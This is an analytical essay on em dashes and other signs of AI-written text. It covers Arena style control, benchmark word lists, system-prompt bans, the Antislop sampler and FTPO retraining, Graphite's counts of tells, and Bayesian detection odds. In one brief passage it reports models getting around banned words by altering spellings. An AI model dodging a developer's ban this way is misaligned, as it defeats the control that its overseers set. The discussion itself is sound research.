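Voters on Chatbot Arena can prefer an answer for its style as well as its content. LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to separate the two in *Does style matter?* (2024), partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and Markdown formatting.

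One way to make such an adjustment is to add a term for style to the formula that links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (s(A) − s(B)))

Here r is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, s is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes answers 200 words longer, and γ is 0.2 per 100 words. The longer answers will win σ(0.4), or 60%, of the votes. Without the style term, the wordier model would get a higher r.

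The adjustment can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains something useful that the shorter one leaves out, and the formula would still count part of that advantage as style.

The same method could show whether voters dislike em dashes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations, more than enough to detect a small preference. If voters chose the answer with fewer dashes 52% of the time, about 4,900 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting it. It is harder to separate the effect of dashes from that of everything else that differs between two models. A model's strength r already includes the average effect of its habits, so the estimate has to come from differences between answers by the same model. If a model puts dashes in nearly every answer, its votes provide little evidence about their effect.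 It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which voters compare an answer with a copy that differs only in punctuation.

Arena's voters also differ from most readers in knowing that a model wrote both answers, so they don't need dashes to identify a machine author. If they still vote against dashes, they must find them ugly, confusing or tiresome.

### Arena's count of dashes

Arena also counts features of the answers directly. On 26 September 2026, it posted a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, based on answers from August and September. Ten of its 12 writing metrics had moved in the direction Arena considers an improvement, and the fall in dashes was the most striking change. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *AI写作特征减少*, reported these figures from the post:

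| Average | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

The metrics overlap, so ten improvements may reflect fewer than ten separate changes. Opus 5.5 used about 19 fewer dashes and semicolons per 1,000 words than Opus 5. It also wrote about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words, as calculated from average sentence lengths. These figures are consistent with the model mostly replacing those marks with full stops, although averages can't prove that it did. If it did, one change in punctuation lowered both the dash and semicolon counts and shortened the sentences.

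IT之家 doesn't say why Arena treats fewer dashes as better. Perhaps it is because dashes can make a text harder to follow. An average answer by Opus 5 contained about seven, or 15.2 per 1,000 words, and some of them may have been unnecessary. But a count doesn't distinguish useful dashes from useless ones, or show whether replacing a dash with a full stop made the sentence clearer or split a single thought across two sentences.

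Another possible reason is that human writers use fewer dashes than Opus 5 did. The eight published essays in Freeburg's comparison averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words. Opus 5 used almost five times that average, and Opus 5.5 uses a quarter of it. The new model is much closer to the human average in absolute terms, but in relative terms it is nearly as far below the average as Opus 5 was above it. The comparison is rough because essays differ from chatbot answers. Both models also fall within the range of the individual essays.

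To measure how closely a model's writing resembles people's, a metric would need a target rate of dash use, and a model could lose points for using too few dashes as well as too many. A metric that only rewards fewer dashes would give its best score to a model that never uses one.

A third possible reason is the dash's reputation as a sign of AI writing. Someone who asks Claude to draft an email may not want the recipient to suspect that Claude wrote it. Using fewer dashes may help, depending on what the recipient believes about them. Someone who asks how to remove a stain doesn't get this benefit if no one else reads the answer.

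### Lists of overused phrases

Some creative-writing benchmarks score models on a set of supposed signs of AI writing. NC-Bench ranks 118 models on one such set, *AI-isms*, as part of a broader creative-writing score. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite comes first on AI-isms with 93.4% but gets 82.4% for creative writing overall. GPT-5.4 with reasoning comes third on AI-isms with 91.6% and gets 91.2% overall.

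Among the top 11 models on AI-isms, the two scores are almost unrelated. This is weak evidence about the full list, because those models' AI-isms scores are all within four points of each other. But it shows that a model can be among the best at avoiding suspect features and still score well below others on the same benchmark's measure of creative writing.

The benchmark also tests for "bad writing habits", including some that hardly anyone would take as a sign of AI. NC-Bench's *Subordinate conjunction sentence starts* scores models on sentences that begin with words such as "although" or "because". The average score is only 32%, but good human writers often begin sentences this way, so a low score is hard to interpret without a score for human fiction on the same scale. The ranking must also depend on something other than each model's average score, because the first-placed model scored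 45.7% and the tenth 54.2%.

Developers can also satisfy a list without improving the writing. A model might replace a listed phrase with an equally stale unlisted one, or keep a habit in a form that the count misses. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer's blog post, reports that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens where earlier models had used em dashes. The programmer checked this impression by searching a database of past conversations. The clearest evidence came from a session in which the programmer switched from another Claude model, Fable, to Opus 5 and changed nothing else. Fable had put 11 em dashes in the comments before the switch.

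A test that counted only em dashes would record this as a large improvement, even if the sentences were otherwise the same. The post describes one person's work and gives no evidence that Anthropic made the change to improve a score. A model's habits also depend heavily on the kind of text. Opus 5 avoided em dashes in code comments but used them 15.2 times per 1,000 words on Arena.

### Fewer dashes, but less natural

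AA-PersonalityBench, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures the default style of models' answers. Each model gets the same 900 questions in English, with no added system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can put before a conversation). 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) reports the results for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

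Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer. Fable 5.2 used about one per 20 answers, a fall of 99%. Its answers were also 43% shorter, but at the same rate per word they would still have averaged about 3.6 dashes each.

The benchmark reports a model's traits as percentiles, which give its position relative to other models:

| Trait | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
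| Expresses itself directly | 60 | 86 |
| Richness of information (combined index) | 96 | 47 |
| Density of information | 100 | 55 |

Percentiles can exaggerate a change if many models have similar scores, because a small difference then moves a model past many others. They also don't show whether a change is an improvement. Someone who wants a quick answer may prefer the new model, while someone exploring an unfamiliar subject may want the detail it leaves out.

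The most surprising result was that, in a direct comparison, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of being judged more natural than the older model, which used many dashes. If each question provided one independent comparison, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, far too small to explain the older model's lead.

The result is good evidence that removing almost all dashes, the most famous tell, doesn't guarantee prose that seems more natural. It doesn't show that removing them made Claude less natural, because the new model also wrote much shorter and more direct answers, which a judge might find abrupt. Fable 5.1 might have scored even higher with fewer dashes and no other change.

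The result depends heavily on who judged what was natural, but 爱范儿 doesn't say whether the judges were people or language models. It names the trait but doesn't define it. People asked to choose the more natural answer might compare the answers to a friend talking, a good magazine article or a style they were used to. A language model's choices would depend on how it was trained.

Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 as communicating more clearly, but 爱范儿 reports that the company has not explained which change in training removed the dashes. A model can communicate more clearly yet seem less natural, because a bare instruction may be clear without sounding like something a person would say in conversation.

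### Verdicts by model judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it can compare thousands of answers quickly and cheaply. But its verdicts can reflect the same preferences that produced the tells.

Peng and colleagues found that most of the reward models they tested favoured the Chinese counterpart of "not X but Y". A reward model is a kind of model judge, so this gives reason to expect chatbots acting as judges to favour such phrases too. But reward models learn from recorded choices, whereas a chatbot judge usually follows written instructions. If those instructions include a list of AI-isms, the chatbot may penalise phrases it would otherwise favour.

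It is therefore risky to assume that all model judges lean the same way. A developer could test a judge with pairs of texts that differ only in one tell, showing each pair in both orders in case the judge favours whichever text comes first. Giving the same pairs to people would help show whether a judge that penalises "delve" reflects readers' taste or only the word's reputation.

Model judges may be better at describing a style than at recognising whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff that compared self-descriptions by seven language models with those of 70 people. The models could identify personality traits in texts, but people distinguished human writing from AI writing more reliably. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, so newer ones may do better.

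If the same holds for chatbot answers, a model judge's ratings of directness deserve more trust than its ratings of whether a text sounds human. Training a model on ratings of how human a text sounds could push it towards whatever the judge rates as human, and those ratings may be as mistaken as many readers' ideas about human writing.

### What a label does to a score

A different bias arises when human judges think less of a text because they believe AI wrote it. Researchers can measure this by giving people the same text and telling a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that a model did. Since the text is identical, any difference in the average rating must come from the label. Testing both human and machine texts, each under both labels, would also show whether readers rate the two kinds of text differently when the label is the same.

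A tell can act as a weak "AI" label. Suppose that labeling a text "AI" lowers its rating by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and that a dash raises the probability a reader assigns to AI authorship from 20% to 50%. If the penalty is proportional to the suspicion, the dash lowers the rating by 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18 points, even if the reader doesn't mind dashes. A developer who sees only the ratings will conclude that texts with dashes are worse.

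Grading studies suggest that this penalty depends on the setting. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, but the teachers in Fleckenstein's experiment did not. Neither study assigned labels at random, so neither isolates the label's effect on ratings.

This effect should be small on Arena, where voters already know that both answers come from models. It could be much larger in a test that mixes human and machine texts without labels, so a dash could lower a model's score there but make no difference on Arena.

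### Quality, resemblance or reputation

User votes are the most defensible measure of quality, if quality means what people like on a quick reading. Counts of dashes and listed phrases are much less defensible. Unless someone has shown that readers understand or enjoy a text more without a listed feature, a low count mainly shows that the model avoids features with a bad reputation.

Only a comparison with human texts can show how closely a model's writing resembles human writing. Franzen reports that Graphite measured a 19% reduction in the gap between Claude's overall word use and that of human writers from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, while Claude's dashes nearly disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses far fewer dashes than people do, yet Druck found that GPT's word choice was becoming less human. A model that uses few dashes may therefore be moving towards human writing or away from it.

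## How laboratories remove known tells, and what appears in their place

A laboratory that wants its model to use fewer em dashes can give the model an instruction, block the dash while the model writes, or change the training. An instruction is quick and easy to add, but the habit returns without it. Changing the training resets the default for every user, though it takes more work and can damage the model's other abilities.

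### Instructions from users

In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would obey requests to avoid em dashes if users put them in their custom instructions, the preferences saved for all future conversations. People had complained for about a year that ChatGPT agreed to such requests and then ignored them. OpenAI did not change the default, so users who had never asked still got dashes, and the change mainly helped people who knew about the dash's reputation and minded it.

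Telling a model to avoid certain words may not fully work, because an instruction only shifts the probabilities that training has produced. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of ways to remove overused phrases, warns that naming an unwanted word can backfire. Researchers call this the pink elephant problem, because it is hard not to think of a pink elephant once someone has mentioned one. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four marked words, it used them less but did not stop.

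An instruction can also describe a way of writing instead of listing words. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.1 includes one against mannered prose, the company's name for metaphor and flourish used in place of direct statement. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a DAIR.AI Academy tutorial, reproduces the instruction, which defines the fault, gives examples, explains why they irritate readers and ends by recommending a literal phrase when there is one. In one example, a mannered writer produces "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying." Anthropic also suggests a shorter version, "Please remove all mannered prose."

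The tutorial argues, without giving measurements, that the long version works better than "Be concise", which sets a goal without identifying the phrases to remove. Gregory Druck of Graphite told Franzen that he often asks models to avoid mannered prose and finds the request useful, but that is also only an impression. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "writing density" as a topic of the Fable 5.1 guide but not of the Fable 5.2 guide. The company may have decided that the newer model no longer needed the advice.

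Some users ban "It was not X, but Y" in their custom instructions. Others install Humanizer, the add-on based on Wikipedia's guide, which is a long instruction that an AI agent reads before it edits a text. Users of such an add-on don't need to know the signs themselves, but it misses phrases that are not on its list, and a copied list becomes outdated unless someone updates it. *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) mentions a more modest tool that only highlights suspicious phrases and lets the writer decide what to do about them.

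### Instructions from the developer

A developer can put similar rules in the system prompt, which applies to every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, and Willison (2026) compared the versions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer version adds the rule "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'." The stated reason is that Claude is honest by default and these words "come off as disingenuous".

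Willison had already quoted the same ban, without the explanation, when comparing the prompts for two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its return suggests that the habit survived, or came back, in later models. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the rule a "hot fix", a programmer's term for a quick repair, and guesses that the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out of the model or was reported too late. Both explanations are possible, and OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex is a known case of a problem reported too late.

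A rule about style can also create a new habit. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the user asked for them. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", meaning they pack short, curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig partly blames the rule. Anthropic relaxed it in Fable 5.1, which is allowed to use lists when they help with clarity. Nobody has published a test comparing the same model's paragraphs with and without the rule.

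System prompts can spread a tell, too. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample answer to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, and the answer's first sentence contains an em dash. When Willison sent Claude the same request, the reply began with the same sentence, including the dash.

Published prompts don't include everything a company tells its model. Willison found that Fable 5.1 also received instructions missing from the published text, and Anthropic does not publish the prompt for its programming tool, Claude Code. A company may therefore have given its model a rule about a tell even if the published prompt contains none.

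### Blocking phrases as the model writes

Software can enforce a ban more strictly than an instruction can. The simplest way is to forbid particular tokens, but a token is often only part of a word. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". To block it, the software would have to forbid "cat", which would also block every other word that starts with that token. When they banned the tokens for 8,000 patterns, the model's writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and its text became incoherent and severely repetitive.

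Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual while the software checks the text against a list of banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
2. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to its first token.
3. It lowers the probability of that token and has the model choose again.

The new probability depends on a setting s, the strength of the ban, between 0 and 1:

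p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

At a strength of 0.2, the software divides the probability by 100. It also discards any candidate that is much less likely than the best one, which keeps the text coherent. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is only about 5% as likely, below the 10% cut-off, so the software discards it and the model writes "tapestry" despite the ban.

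The result is different if the model has a reasonable alternative. Suppose "tapestry" has a probability of 0.3 and "mixture" 0.2 in a story about city life. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.003, which is 1.5% of the probability of "mixture", so the software discards "tapestry".

With the strongest setting, the sampler removed every banned phrase, and the writing score rose slightly. But going back and rewriting cut writing speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns, so a text took about 3 times as long, and by 96% with a list of 8,000, so it took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users would need such long lists. For a company with millions of users, even the smaller delay would be expensive.

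### Filtering and retraining

Removing a habit from the model itself avoids that delay. A developer can filter the training data, as OpenAI did with examples that contained goblins and similar creatures. Filtering suits a word like "goblin", which few answers need. It would not work for "and", the word that the models in The Economist's comparison overused most, because hardly any text would be left. For common words, a developer would have to adjust how often they appear in the examples. Filtering also doesn't change the reward signal, so if that signal still favours a word, later training can bring it back. OpenAI combined its filter with other fixes, so the filter's separate effect is unknown.

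Another way is to train the model on examples of what to avoid. Paech and colleagues automated this for fiction. They first had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit prompts, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. A ratio this large is possible only because the name is rare in human writing, but the models did repeat themselves. For example, Mistral Small 3.1 used the phrase "eyes never leaving" 102 times in answers to 96 prompts.

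The sampler generated new stories while applying a ban list of the most overused phrases. Each time it backtracked to avoid a banned phrase, the software saved the story so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

The researchers then trained the model on these records with a method they call Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each alternative, the method calculates its lead over the rejected token:

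Δ = logit(alternative) − logit(rejected)

Training increases Δ, an alternative's lead over the rejected token, up to a target margin, m. Each alternative is weighted by (m − Δ) / m, limited to values between 0 and 1. With a margin of 2, an alternative that trails the rejected token has a weight of 1, and one that leads by 1 has a weight of 0.5. One that leads by 2 or more has a weight of 0, so training stops increasing its lead. Two penalties limit side effects. The first restrains the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives only when they move more than a small amount, and the second keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

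Paech and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The table shows some of their results for Gemma.

| Version | Banned patterns removed | Writing score | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
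| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The gentler method removed at least as many banned phrases and did much less harm. The version trained on 2,000 patterns still dropped from 59.0% to 55.9% on a test of general knowledge, but the one trained on 8,000 showed no drop. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained less of it and removed only 66% of the banned phrases.

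They also tried the method without its safeguards. When they effectively switched off the margin, the model avoided 98% of the banned phrases, more than any other version in the table, so it would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only those phrases. But its writing score fell to 19.6, and its output degenerated into repetitions of single words.

Language models gave all the writing scores. GPT-5 judged the shorter pieces, mostly on errors, coherence and repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long stories. So the scores are better evidence that the training did not break the model than that people would enjoy its stories more. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the assessment and for tests on other kinds of text.

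The removal rates cover only phrases on the list. The software allows repeated rounds because, according to a comment in its settings, more overused phrases emerge after the first ban. The new phrases do not necessarily replace everything the ban removed. When the researchers compared models by their 200 most overused words and phrases, the retrained Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model they tested.

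### Counting tells in ten models

The Antislop experiments made precisely known changes to each model, but outsiders studying commercial models can only compare one version's writing with the next. The largest such comparison comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. In September 2026, Druck and two colleagues collected 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT and had nine models write about the same topics, producing 90,000 machine articles. An update on 1 October added Claude Opus 5.5 and used 9,974 of the topics. Every model received the same fixed prompt, which did not ask it to sound human or avoid tells.

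Graphite counts a word, phrase or pattern as a tell if it is at least twice as frequent in a model's articles as in the human ones, after adjusting for the amount of text. It must also reach a minimum frequency, which excludes most chance differences. A pattern, or "frame", can have gaps of up to three words. For example, Opus 5 used "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did, and the gap could hold "tool" or "business plan".

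| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes, compared with people | 88% fewer | About as many | About 99% fewer |
| Number of tells | About 3,700 | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Mannered-prose score (people: 6.65) | 7.91 | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Distance from human word use | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

Graphite found 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5.5's web articles, compared with 2.92 in Opus 5's. Druck counts a double hyphen as an em dash, so Opus 5.5 cannot have reached this rate just by typing two hyphens instead, as Opus 5 did in the code comments described in *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*. Both models used the dash far more often in the chat answers that Arena counted.

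OpenAI's models changed in the same direction. Astra uses em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5 did and 88% less often than people do, so GPT-5 must have used them about 2.4 times as often as people.

The distance in the last row compares how often each word occurs in the machine and human articles, and a lower figure means more similar word use. It fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 but rose by 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Removing dashes would hardly improve a model's score, because the measure compares words. Franzen points out that a low score also doesn't mean readers would mistake a particular article for human work.

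The mannered-prose scores are less reliable. Claude Opus 5 gave articles on 1,000 of the topics a score from 0 to 100, and because it writes in a mannered way itself, it may judge the style differently from a human reader. Still, the same judge scored all the models, and the 37% fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is large. Claude's score had risen 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5, so Anthropic had let this habit grow before reducing it.

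The 2,548 tells represent far fewer separate habits, because a phrase and a longer phrase that contains it can both count. A phrase that drops from ten times the human rate to three times still counts as one tell, so a model can improve a lot without its total changing much. The human articles also come from many authors, while each model is in effect a single author. A prolific journalist compared with the same collection would probably have plenty of "tells" too. Counting them for a few individual writers would show how many of a model's 2,548 go beyond what one writer's style normally produces.

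Graphite sells services for search engines and AI assistants and benefits from the attention such studies attract. But it has published the articles and the tells for download, so anyone can check the counts.

### What replaced the old tells

Astra uses well-known AI expressions, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers do, so anyone looking for them would find its articles less suspicious than the human ones. But it uses corrective phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as people do. These phrases have much the same function as "not X but Y", which is to state what something isn't.

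According to Druck, Opus 5.5 also uses phrases related to that construction, such as "rather than simply" (32 times as often as people) and "is more than a _ it" (98 times as often). It now often tells readers what is important, too, using "this matters" at 116 times the human rate. It uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. But Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does. Graphite's prompt had no rule against the phrase, so the change seems to come from the model itself.

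Removing one word can turn another into a tell because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%, so any probability a banned word loses goes to the other options. Suppose that after "This article" a model writes "delves" 30% of the time, "explores" 35%, "examines" 20% and "discusses" 15%. If the developer blocks "delves" and the others keep their proportions, "explores" rises to 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. If people write "explores" 25% of the time in that position, the model has gone from using it 1.4 times as often as they do to twice as often, which makes it a tell by Graphite's definition. Training on several alternatives at once, as Paech and colleagues did with the princess's name, can spread the increase more evenly.

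A model can also keep a habit in a different form. Paech and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which models got around banned words by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related forms. Opus 5's double hyphens in code comments look like a similar substitution, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company had discouraged the dash there.

But most new tells probably don't come from attempts to remove old ones. Graphite found slightly more tells in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. If Sol had about 3,600, roughly 1,400 of Astra's were new. The public has complained about a few dozen expressions at most, and removing those could hardly have created so many new ones. Each new model is trained with different data and rewards, which can produce unplanned habits, as they did with the goblins. Astra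 uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, and Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, though neither phrase is a famous sign of AI writing.

The total number of tells sometimes falls. Graphite counted 3,746 in Claude Opus 4, 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5, a drop of 29% from Opus 4 to Opus 5. By this measure, Claude's writing has become more like people's, though far more slowly than the near disappearance of its dashes might suggest.

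### What the companies say about their aims

Anthropic's own statements describe the goal as a more capable model that communicates better, though the fall in dashes could be read as a response to public mockery. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), presents the model as better at coding and office work, safer, and cheaper to run. The summary of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) covers its abilities and risks. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the company said the new model communicates better, and that users of Opus 5 had been concerned about this. Six days after the launch, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) described both new models as writing "more clearly than our previous generation of models".

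Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* is a little more specific, stating that the model's reports on long tasks "say plainly what it did, what it found, and what it needs from you". These statements are all about clarity. None mentions em dashes or a wish to sound less like a machine, or explains how Anthropic trained the model to write more clearly.

OpenAI has been more open about particular habits. Altman said on a podcast that ChatGPT had too many dashes, and the company published its investigation of the goblins. OpenAI therefore probably reduced the dashes on purpose, but Altman's remark does not explain how, or why Astra now uses so many fewer than people do.

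Everything else about the laboratories' intent is inference by outsiders. Druck told Franzen, "My guess is they have sort of targeted evals", meaning tests for particular tells that developers try to remove. Graphite's study cannot confirm this, because it compares finished models rather than training decisions.

The blogger cmart argued in August 2026 that Claude's recognisable voice must be at least partly deliberate, since GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 wrote more normally. The argument is weak, because a company can give its model a habit without meaning to. cmart also notes that Anthropic's public essays sound nothing like Claude, and offers several explanations, labelled as conjectures. In the most speculative one, some people at Anthropic want Claude's text to be easy to recognise, while the company's copy editors remove the same features from its essays. There is no evidence for this.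 cmart's prediction that the market would push Anthropic to tone down the voice looks better, because the model released seven weeks later had a lower mannered-prose score.

The counts are some evidence that Anthropic targeted the em dash. If the company had trained Opus 5.5 only to write more clearly, some dashes would probably have remained, since clear writers use them too. Of the eight human essays in Freeburg's comparison, the one with the fewest dashes still had 0.3 per 1,000 words, 20 times the rate of Opus 5.5. But two Llama models in the same comparison used no dashes, and Meta is not known to have tried to remove them. Semicolons also became much rarer in Opus 5.5's chat answers, although few people treat them as a sign of AI. That decline fits a general move towards shorter sentences.

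Graphite also measured how strongly 11 known tells, including formulaic endings and words associated with AI, distinguish Claude's articles from human ones. Their combined strength fell by half between Opus 4 and Opus 5, but by only 6% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was trying to remove a list of such tells from its newest model, it had much more success with the dash than with the others.

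## What a tell is worth once writers and models adjust

A tell's likelihood ratio can change over time, because models and people both change how they write. Let m(t) be how often a feature occurs per 1,000 words of machine text at time t, and h(t) how often it occurs in human text. The ratio is then:

LR(t) = m(t) / h(t)

When laboratories make their models use a feature less, the ratio of model use to human use falls. By Graphite's counts, GPT-5 used about 2.4 times as many em dashes as people, and GPT-6 Astra uses 0.12 times as many. If human writers had instead halved their use of em dashes while GPT-5 kept its rate, the ratio would have doubled to 4.8. So when people avoid a feature, it becomes a stronger tell, which hurts those who still use it.

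Readers find out about these changes late. A simple way to include this is to assume that the ratio they believe in, B, is the true ratio from some time ago:

B(t) = m(t − d) / h(t − d)

Writers who fear being accused of using AI respond to what readers believe about a tell, not to how well it actually distinguishes AI writing from human writing. They may therefore keep deleting em dashes long after models have stopped using them. Gregory Druck of Graphite told Franzen that public perceptions could lag behind new models. He remembered a presenter pausing to explain that a person had written the em dash on a slide.

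Drucker describes readers attacking Nike over a dash in May 2026. By then, dashes were already an outdated sign of AI writing for some models. In Freeburg's comparison, GPT-5.4 used fewer dashes than the average human essay, while Claude Opus 4.6 still used almost three times the human average.

### The em dash, worked through

Druck gives the human rate only in relation to the models, but reports that Claude Opus 5 used dashes about as often as human writers did before ChatGPT. Opus 5 used 2.92 per 1,000 words, so the human rate was about 2.9. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015. If dashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of finding at least one in a 1,000-word article is:

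P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate)

This gives 1 − e^(−2.9), or 94.5%, for human articles and 1 − e^(−0.015), or 1.5%, for Opus 5.5. The likelihood ratio of a dash is therefore 1.5 / 94.5, or about 0.016.

| Source of the article | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Chance of at least one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers before ChatGPT | 2.9 | 94.5% | |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 99.9% | 1.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.35 | 29% | 0.31 |
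| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.016 |

Suppose that humans wrote four in five articles and Opus 5.5 wrote the rest. A dash is about 63 times as likely in a human article as in an Opus 5.5 article, so by Bayes' rule, finding one lowers the probability of machine authorship from 20% to 0.4%. A reader who still believes that a dash doubles the odds of machine authorship would raise that probability to 33%.

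By this calculation, a single dash in a long article was hardly evidence of AI even when GPT-5 was new, because nearly every human article had one too. A dash was stronger evidence in a short text. A 30-word text, about the length of Nike's caption, would have a 19% chance of containing a dash at GPT-5's rate and an 8% chance at the human rate, a ratio of 2.3.

The formula also makes the absence of a dash look like strong evidence of AI. Only 5.5% of human articles would have none, compared with 98.5% of Opus 5.5's, a ratio of 18. This figure is much less reliable than the other one, because some writers use many more dashes than others. One of Freeburg's eight human essays had 17.1 per 1,000 words. If every writer had the same rate of 2.9, fewer than one 1,000-word article in ten million would contain that many. 99% Invisible reports that novelists differ too, with a dash every 224 words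 in *Oliver Twist* and every 90 in *Jane Eyre*.

Suppose that half of all writers never use dashes and the other half use 5.8 per 1,000 words. The average is still 2.9, but now half of human articles have no dash. A dash is still strong evidence of a person, at 33 to 1, but Opus 5.5 is now only twice as likely as a person to write an article without one. So replacing the old rule with a rule to suspect every article without dashes would be a mistake. For a known writer, the right human rate is that writer's own, as Miranda argues.

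Genre can change the result even more. According to IT之家, Opus 5.5 used 0.8 dashes per 1,000 words in chat answers, over 50 times its rate in Graphite's articles. Human rates differ too. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* gives 5.79 per 10,000 words of web text in early 2023, or about 0.6 per 1,000. At that rate, a dash is still about 30 times as likely in a human text as in one of Opus 5.5's articles. But it is 1.25 times as likely in one of the model's chat answers as in a human text, so it is again very weak evidence of AI.

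Readers also rarely know that a text must come from either a person or the newest Claude, Opus 5.5. If one machine article in ten came from GPT-5 and the rest from Opus 5.5, 11% of machine articles would contain a dash, and the ratio would rise from 0.016 to 0.12. The effect would be the same if people added dashes to one in ten of Opus 5.5's articles when editing them.

A good deal of older machine text is probably still online. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten web pages in a random sample from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. Pew's dash count had nearly doubled by early 2026. If people had not changed their habits and the AI share was already a tenth, that rise would require about six dashes per 1,000 words on the AI pages. That rate is plausible for the models of 2025 and far above the rate for models of late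 2026. The two Pew samples differ, so this is only a rough check.

The human rate may also have fallen since 2022, which Graphite's data would not show because its human articles all predate ChatGPT. Even if people now used half as many dashes, a dash would still be 51 times as likely in a human article as in one by Opus 5.5. People would have to give up 99.5% of their dashes to match Opus 5.5's rate.

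### When people know the rule

Computer scientists have studied a general form of this problem. In the game that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe, a player called Jury publishes a rule, f, that gives every possible input a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player called Contestant has an input x and may change it to y, at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises:

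f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 when an input goes from rejected to accepted. Contestant therefore changes a rejected input only if some acceptable one can be reached at a cost below 2, and then picks the one with the lowest cost. Jury tries to judge the original input correctly, knowing that Contestant will respond this way.

Their main example is school admissions. Children whose parents own many books do better at school, so a school might count books to choose pupils. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. A spammer trying to spread a malicious link can't adjust in the same way, because removing the link would make the message pointless.

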